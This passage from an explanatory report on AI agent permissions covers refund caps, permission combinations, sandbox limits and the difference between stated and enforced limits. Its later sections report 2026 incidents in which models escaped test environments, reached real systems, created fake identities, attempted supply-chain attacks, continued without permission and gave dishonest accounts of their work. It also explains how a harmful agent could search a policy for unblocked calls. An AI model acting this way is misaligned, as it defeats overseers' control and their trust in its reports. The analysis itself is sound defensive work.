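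Broader surveys are even less informative about enforcement. Help Net Security cites McKinsey figures in which 80% of organizations have adopted AI and 10% have AI governance. "Governance" could mean a written policy or a committee, so the figures don't show how many organizations check tool calls.

### Can a person approve every step?

At a conference in Washington on 21 October 2026, two US officials disagreed about how closely humans should supervise agents (MeriTalk, 2026). Ajay Phogat, an adviser at Customs and Border Protection, said that a human must always be "in the loop". Rudolf Rojas, a security lead at the Department of Agriculture, doubted that agencies could keep a person involved at every step, given staff cuts and limited support from contractors. He wanted agents to do the work and report back, with narrow privileges and continuous monitoring to limit the danger.

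Neither official offered data, and Phogat may have meant supervising an agent's goals rather than approving each call. Recent product changes favor Rojas's view of what is practical. In May 2026, Cursor stopped offering new users its "Ask Every Time" mode, though they can still get the same behavior by leaving the list of allowed commands empty. Haugland argues that approval fatigue undermines the purpose of asking for approval, especially when people run several agents at once.

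The AWS and SANS guidance falls between the two officials' positions. Under it, high-impact actions go to a person, however confident the system is, and low-impact ones run unattended. Each organization has to decide which actions are high-impact. In the GitLost demonstration, a private file leaked through a public GitHub comment, an action that might seem low-impact.

Rojas also said he wouldn't give an agent his own privileges. This is stricter than the guidance's advice on data, which lets an agent see whatever its user can see. If agencies can't review every action, they have to rely more on permissions to limit what an agent can do, and an employee's full access is usually far more than a single task needs.

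## Do capabilities limit the harm when an agent misuses what it was granted?

Narrow permissions would matter to those agencies even if nobody attacked an agent. An agent can misread a request, or pursue a goal its user never set, while making only permitted calls. The harm then comes from authority the agent properly holds, so there is no confused deputy.

### Permission and authority

Miller and Shapiro distinguish a program's permissions, which cover only what it may do directly, from its authority, which includes everything it can cause through others. The lecture slides *Capabilities* (Aarhus University, 2023) apply this distinction to Hardy's compiler. The customer had no permission to write to the billing file, but had the authority to overwrite it because the compiler would do so on request.

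A cautious estimate of a program's authority looks only at permissions. It assumes that every program will do the worst it can, and counts everything within reach when references are followed from one program to the next. This can reliably rule out an effect on a given object, but otherwise shows only that an effect is possible. A tighter estimate also considers how some of the programs behave. For example, permissions alone suggest that anyone who runs the Unix command for changing a password might be able to rewrite the whole password file, but someone who has read the command's code can rule that out. *Permission and Authority Revisited* (Drossopoulou, Noble and colleagues, 2016) proposed formal definitions of permission, authority and several such bounds on authority.

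The tighter estimate is of little use for a language model. The model's output depends on everything it reads and can vary between runs, so nobody can show from its code that it will never make a particular call. The ordinary software around the model is more predictable. For example, a refund tool that rejects any amount above $200 will do so whatever the model writes.

The distinction between permission and authority also matters when agents talk to each other. An agent that can read customer files and answers questions about them gives other agents the authority, in Miller and Shapiro's sense, to read those files, even if they have no permission to do so. Suresh and Gao write that communication in AgentCap "does not imply authority", because an agent that learns something from another can still act on outside systems only with its own tokens, but this shows only that communication doesn't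 grant permission.

Miller and Shapiro find it unclear whether Saltzer and Schroeder's rule of least privilege refers to permission or authority. A policy can set an agent's permissions, but the agent's user cares about its authority, meaning what it can cause to happen.

### Ten refunds of at most $200

Suppose an online shop keeps $400,000 in its payment account. An agent with an unrestricted key could pay out all of it. The shop instead lets the agent make ten refunds, each of at most $200 and each to a verified customer. The most the shop can lose directly is

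10 × $200 = $2,000

The limit reduces the worst direct loss to 0.5% of the balance, whether the agent makes mistakes, follows a stranger's instruction or sets out to cause harm.

All ten refunds may still be unjustified. Software can check that the recipient is a customer and that the amount is low enough, but the shop left the agent to decide whether a parcel arrived broken.

The shop could limit each refund to what the customer paid and refuse a second refund on the same order. Each of these checks replaces part of the agent's judgment with a fact that software can look up. But if software could check everything that makes a refund justified, the shop wouldn't need an agent to decide.

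The limit also depends on counting all the refunds. ScopeGate's ceiling applies to each payment, and its published rules don't include a running total. An AgentCap payment token allows one call, but none of the seven conditions for issuing a token limits how many an agent can receive. The shop therefore needs a separate count that covers every session and every copy of the agent. Otherwise, fifty copies with ten refunds each could give away $100,000.

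The refund limit also doesn't protect customers who are wrongly denied refunds. If the agent uses up the limit by giving ten refunds to the wrong people, a customer with a valid claim has to wait until someone raises it. The agent could also reject every valid claim. Permissions can't prevent this kind of harm because they allow actions but don't require them.

### Permissions that combine

Ten refunds do at most ten times the harm of one. Other permissions are harmless separately but dangerous together. In the GitLost demonstration, for example, an agent read a private file and then posted a public comment.

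AgentCap's policies can forbid such combinations of permissions. The customer-service policy forbids six of its 28 possible pairs, and the banking policy forbids nine of 55.

Some dangers arise only when an agent has three permissions together, like the mix of sensitive data, untrusted content and external communication that the AWS and SANS guidance warns against. Any two of these may be acceptable. AgentCap turns a rule against three groups of permissions into rules against each pair, so a developer can't forbid the three together without also forbidding every two of them. Larger combinations are also harder to review, since 11 permissions make 165 sets of three.

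Dividing permissions among several agents helps only if the agents can't pass on what they learn.

### Effects without a price

The refund calculation depends on a maximum loss per call, which many tools don't have. Suppose the shop also lets its agent send ten emails a day. Software can enforce that limit, but a single email might contain anything from a harmless mistake to the whole customer list.

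Some effects are also permanent. The shop may recover a mistaken refund, but it can't take back customers' addresses that the agent has emailed to outsiders. Revoking the agent's permission only prevents further emails.

A designer can sometimes replace an action with one that is easier to undo. A tool might move files to a holding folder for 30 days instead of deleting them, or prepare drafts for a person to send. This form of attenuation protects against mistakes without requiring anyone to estimate how much harm they could do, as long as someone notices the mistakes in time.

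### Harm that passes through people

Miller and Shapiro's method for estimating authority follows connections between programs and stops at devices, such as a screen or a network connection, that link the computer to the outside world, so it leaves out what an agent can do through people. If an agent can write to a manager who can raise its refund limit, its authority includes any increase it can persuade the manager to approve. Any system that lets an agent ask a person for wider permissions deliberately creates this route to more authority.

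Simulations by the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, provide some evidence that models try to deceive people. When the institute tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before release, the model sometimes created fake identities to deceive software developers and tried to introduce malicious code into open-source projects, according to Eastern Eye's *OpenAI scraps GPT-6.1 Astra release after safety tests raise concerns*. Because these were simulations, they don't show how often real developers would have believed the model.

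An agent can also cause harm by giving bad advice. Suppose the shop's owner asks whether a supplier's contract is safe to sign. The agent overlooks an expensive clause and says yes, and the owner signs. The agent made no tool call and the owner used only their own authority, so removing every tool from the agent would not have prevented the mistake. Mellafe Zuvic acknowledges that ScopeGate doesn't constrain text returned to a user.

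### A shell is more than one permission

Permission to make a refund covers a specific effect. Permission to run shell commands may also be a single line in a policy, but those commands can do anything the installed programs and the user's account allow.

Miller and Shapiro explain why counting permissions can mislead. Permission depends on where an observer draws the boundary between the system that makes the rules and the programs that run on it, while authority doesn't. If the boundary is drawn at the tool gateway, the agent has one permission, to call the shell, but if it is drawn at the operating system, the agent's shell commands have permission to use thousands of files.

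A sandbox limits what an agent's commands can reach, but the harm they cause can extend further. A coding agent confined to one folder can introduce an error into a shop's billing program. The shop later runs that program outside the sandbox, with permission to charge its customers. The agent never had permission to charge anyone, but it had the authority to cause wrong charges, just as Hardy's customer had authority over the billing file.

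### Does the cause of a bad call matter?

Mellafe Zuvic argues that ScopeGate's protection does not depend on why a model makes a harmful call, and compares prompt injection with tampering before deployment. Developers can scan a model's files for some kinds of malicious code, but it is much harder to detect a behavior trained into the model that appears only when it reads a certain phrase. But prompt injection and tampering both lead to a proposed tool call, and ScopeGate refuses a payment to an unapproved account in either case.

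The same reasoning extends to an agent that makes a mistake or pursues a harmful goal of its own. The reasoning is sound for any single call, because ScopeGate's decision is based on the call, the policy and a few trusted details, none of which shows why the agent made the call.

How well a policy limits harm depends on what causes the misuse. An attacker who injects an instruction usually requests one act and may know nothing about the policy. An agent that seeks harm itself could search the permitted calls for the most damaging ones. Suppose there are 100 ways to harm a shop, and the policy blocks 99. An attacker who requests one at random succeeds 1% of the time, while an agent that can try all 100 will always find the one that is not blocked.

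AgentCap makes such a search harder by cutting off an agent after three refusals in a row. Three random tries have a 3% chance of finding the gap. But an agent that already knows which calls the policy allows doesn't need to try the forbidden ones.

The cause of the misuse also affects how much of the refund limit an agent is likely to use. If an agent wrongly approves one refund in 20, and each is for $200, the average loss over ten refunds is $100. An agent trying to do harm could cost the shop the full $2,000. Unless someone marked those refunds as anomalies, AgentCap would count them as normal outcomes and raise the agent's trust score from 0.80 to about 0.82.

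ScopeGate's test against an adaptive attacker doesn't address this problem, because it didn't measure how much damage the attacker could do with authorized calls.

Many of the other defenses depend heavily on the cause, because their designers built them to stop untrusted text from influencing an agent:

| Limit | Injected instruction | Agent's own mistake | Agent seeking harm |
|---|---|---|---|
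| Maximum number and size of payments | Caps the direct loss | Caps the direct loss | Caps the direct loss, but the agent may use the whole allowance |
| Approved list of payees | Blocks payments to anyone else | Blocks payments to anyone else | Blocks payments to anyone else, but the agent can choose among those listed |
| Integrity labels, or a fence | Can block calls made after reading untrusted text | No effect if the agent has read only trusted text | No effect if the agent has read only trusted text |
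| Plan fixed before reading untrusted text | Prevents extra calls | Carries out the mistaken plan | Carries out the harmful plan |

AgentCap's check on the source of an argument is harder to classify because Suresh and Gao describe it in two ways. One description requires support from trusted context, and the other rejects values supported only by untrusted content. An account number the model made up has no support from either source, so it would fail under the first description but could pass under the second. The result depends on how the software handles a value with no source.

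Dongol's proofs don't cover harmful plans either, because they trust the planner and deal only with what an attacker learns.

### Stated and enforced limits in 2026

In several incidents in 2026, agents went beyond what their developers intended while working on tasks the developers had assigned. The incidents differ in whether software enforced the limits on the agent or the model only received them as instructions.

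In July, Anthropic disclosed that three Claude models had gained unauthorized access to the real systems of three organizations during cybersecurity tests. The models' instructions described a simulated environment with no internet access, but the environment was connected to the internet (Tarre, *Anthropic says Claude models accessed real systems in tests*, 2026). Axios attributes this to a misunderstanding between Anthropic and a testing partner (*Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing*, 2026). Anthropic reviewed 141,006 test runs and found the three incidents in six of them.

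The models were given a task that involved breaking into computers and were misinformed about which computers they could reach. *Anthropic Finds Claude Breached Real Companies During Security Evaluations* (Paganini, 2026) reports that each of the three models behaved differently once there was evidence that the targets were real. The limit on internet access therefore depended on how each model interpreted its instructions. If the test software had connected the models only to the practice machines, the misunderstanding should not have exposed anyone else's machines.

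Enforced limits can fail too. Anthropic began its review after OpenAI disclosed that several of its own models had used a previously unknown software flaw to break out of an isolated test environment. The models then reached the working systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models and data. In September, another OpenAI model exploited a flaw in network settings to get answers from an outside chatbot, according to The Korea Times' *OpenAI scraps release of new model over safety concerns* (2026). Miller and Shapiro's rule that "only connectivity begets connectivity" assumes that the underlying system enforces it correctly, and in both cases the enforcement had flaws.

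OpenAI suspended training of its most powerful models after the September incident. Training resumed in October with stronger protections and the models disconnected from the internet, according to The Insider's Russian-language report *OpenAI выпустила ИИ-модель для кибербезопасности GPT-6 Cyber*.

GPT-6.1 Astra, which OpenAI had planned to release in October, is a different model from the one in the September incident. The Standard's *OpenAI shelves new AI model release over safety concerns* quotes Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, as saying that Astra "didn't quite meet the bar in terms of staying within scope and authorization". According to Mint's *OpenAI scraps release of new AI model over safety concerns*, the model would continue tasks without asking permission and sometimes turn to outside tools and services even if that might be unsafe. It also wasn't always honest about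 what it had done.

These findings concern how well the model kept to limits on its own. Software can refuse access to an outside service or hold a call until the user approves it. It can't make a model describe its work honestly, but it can keep a separate record of the calls. AgentCap records each call when allowing or refusing it, so the record doesn't depend on the agent's later account. However, the record includes the intent the model declared, which may be false.

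The AI Security Institute's simulations are the clearest evidence that stated limits are not enough. GPT-6 Astra carried out an unsanctioned attack on a software supply chain in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. In some tests it continued even after being told that anything not listed was out of scope. Sometimes it reasoned that an action was out of scope and went ahead anyway, for example because it believed the action was harmless, so a clearer instruction might not have helped.

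Eastern Eye reported that OpenAI's standard safeguards were off during the test and that the model might have behaved differently because it recognized a simulation. The rates therefore don't show how often the released product would cross a limit.

Training can make models more likely to respect stated limits. The Insider reports that in a test modeled on the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI's GPT-6 Cyber went out of bounds less than 1% of the time, compared with about 5% for its predecessor. OpenAI is still concerned that a model may recognize such tests and change its behavior. Even a low rate matters when a company runs many agents. At 1%, ten out of 1,000 agents would cross the limit on average if each had one opportunity.

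Jain told Mint that developers have to balance keeping a model within scope against avoiding "laziness", when the model gives up as soon as it meets difficulty. Enforced limits could ease this trade-off, because developers could train a model to keep trying without relying only on its judgment about where to stop. But a more persistent model would also try harder to get around any obstacle to finishing its task, including the limits themselves. In both the Hugging Face and chatbot incidents, OpenAI's models found a flaw in the limits meant to contain them.
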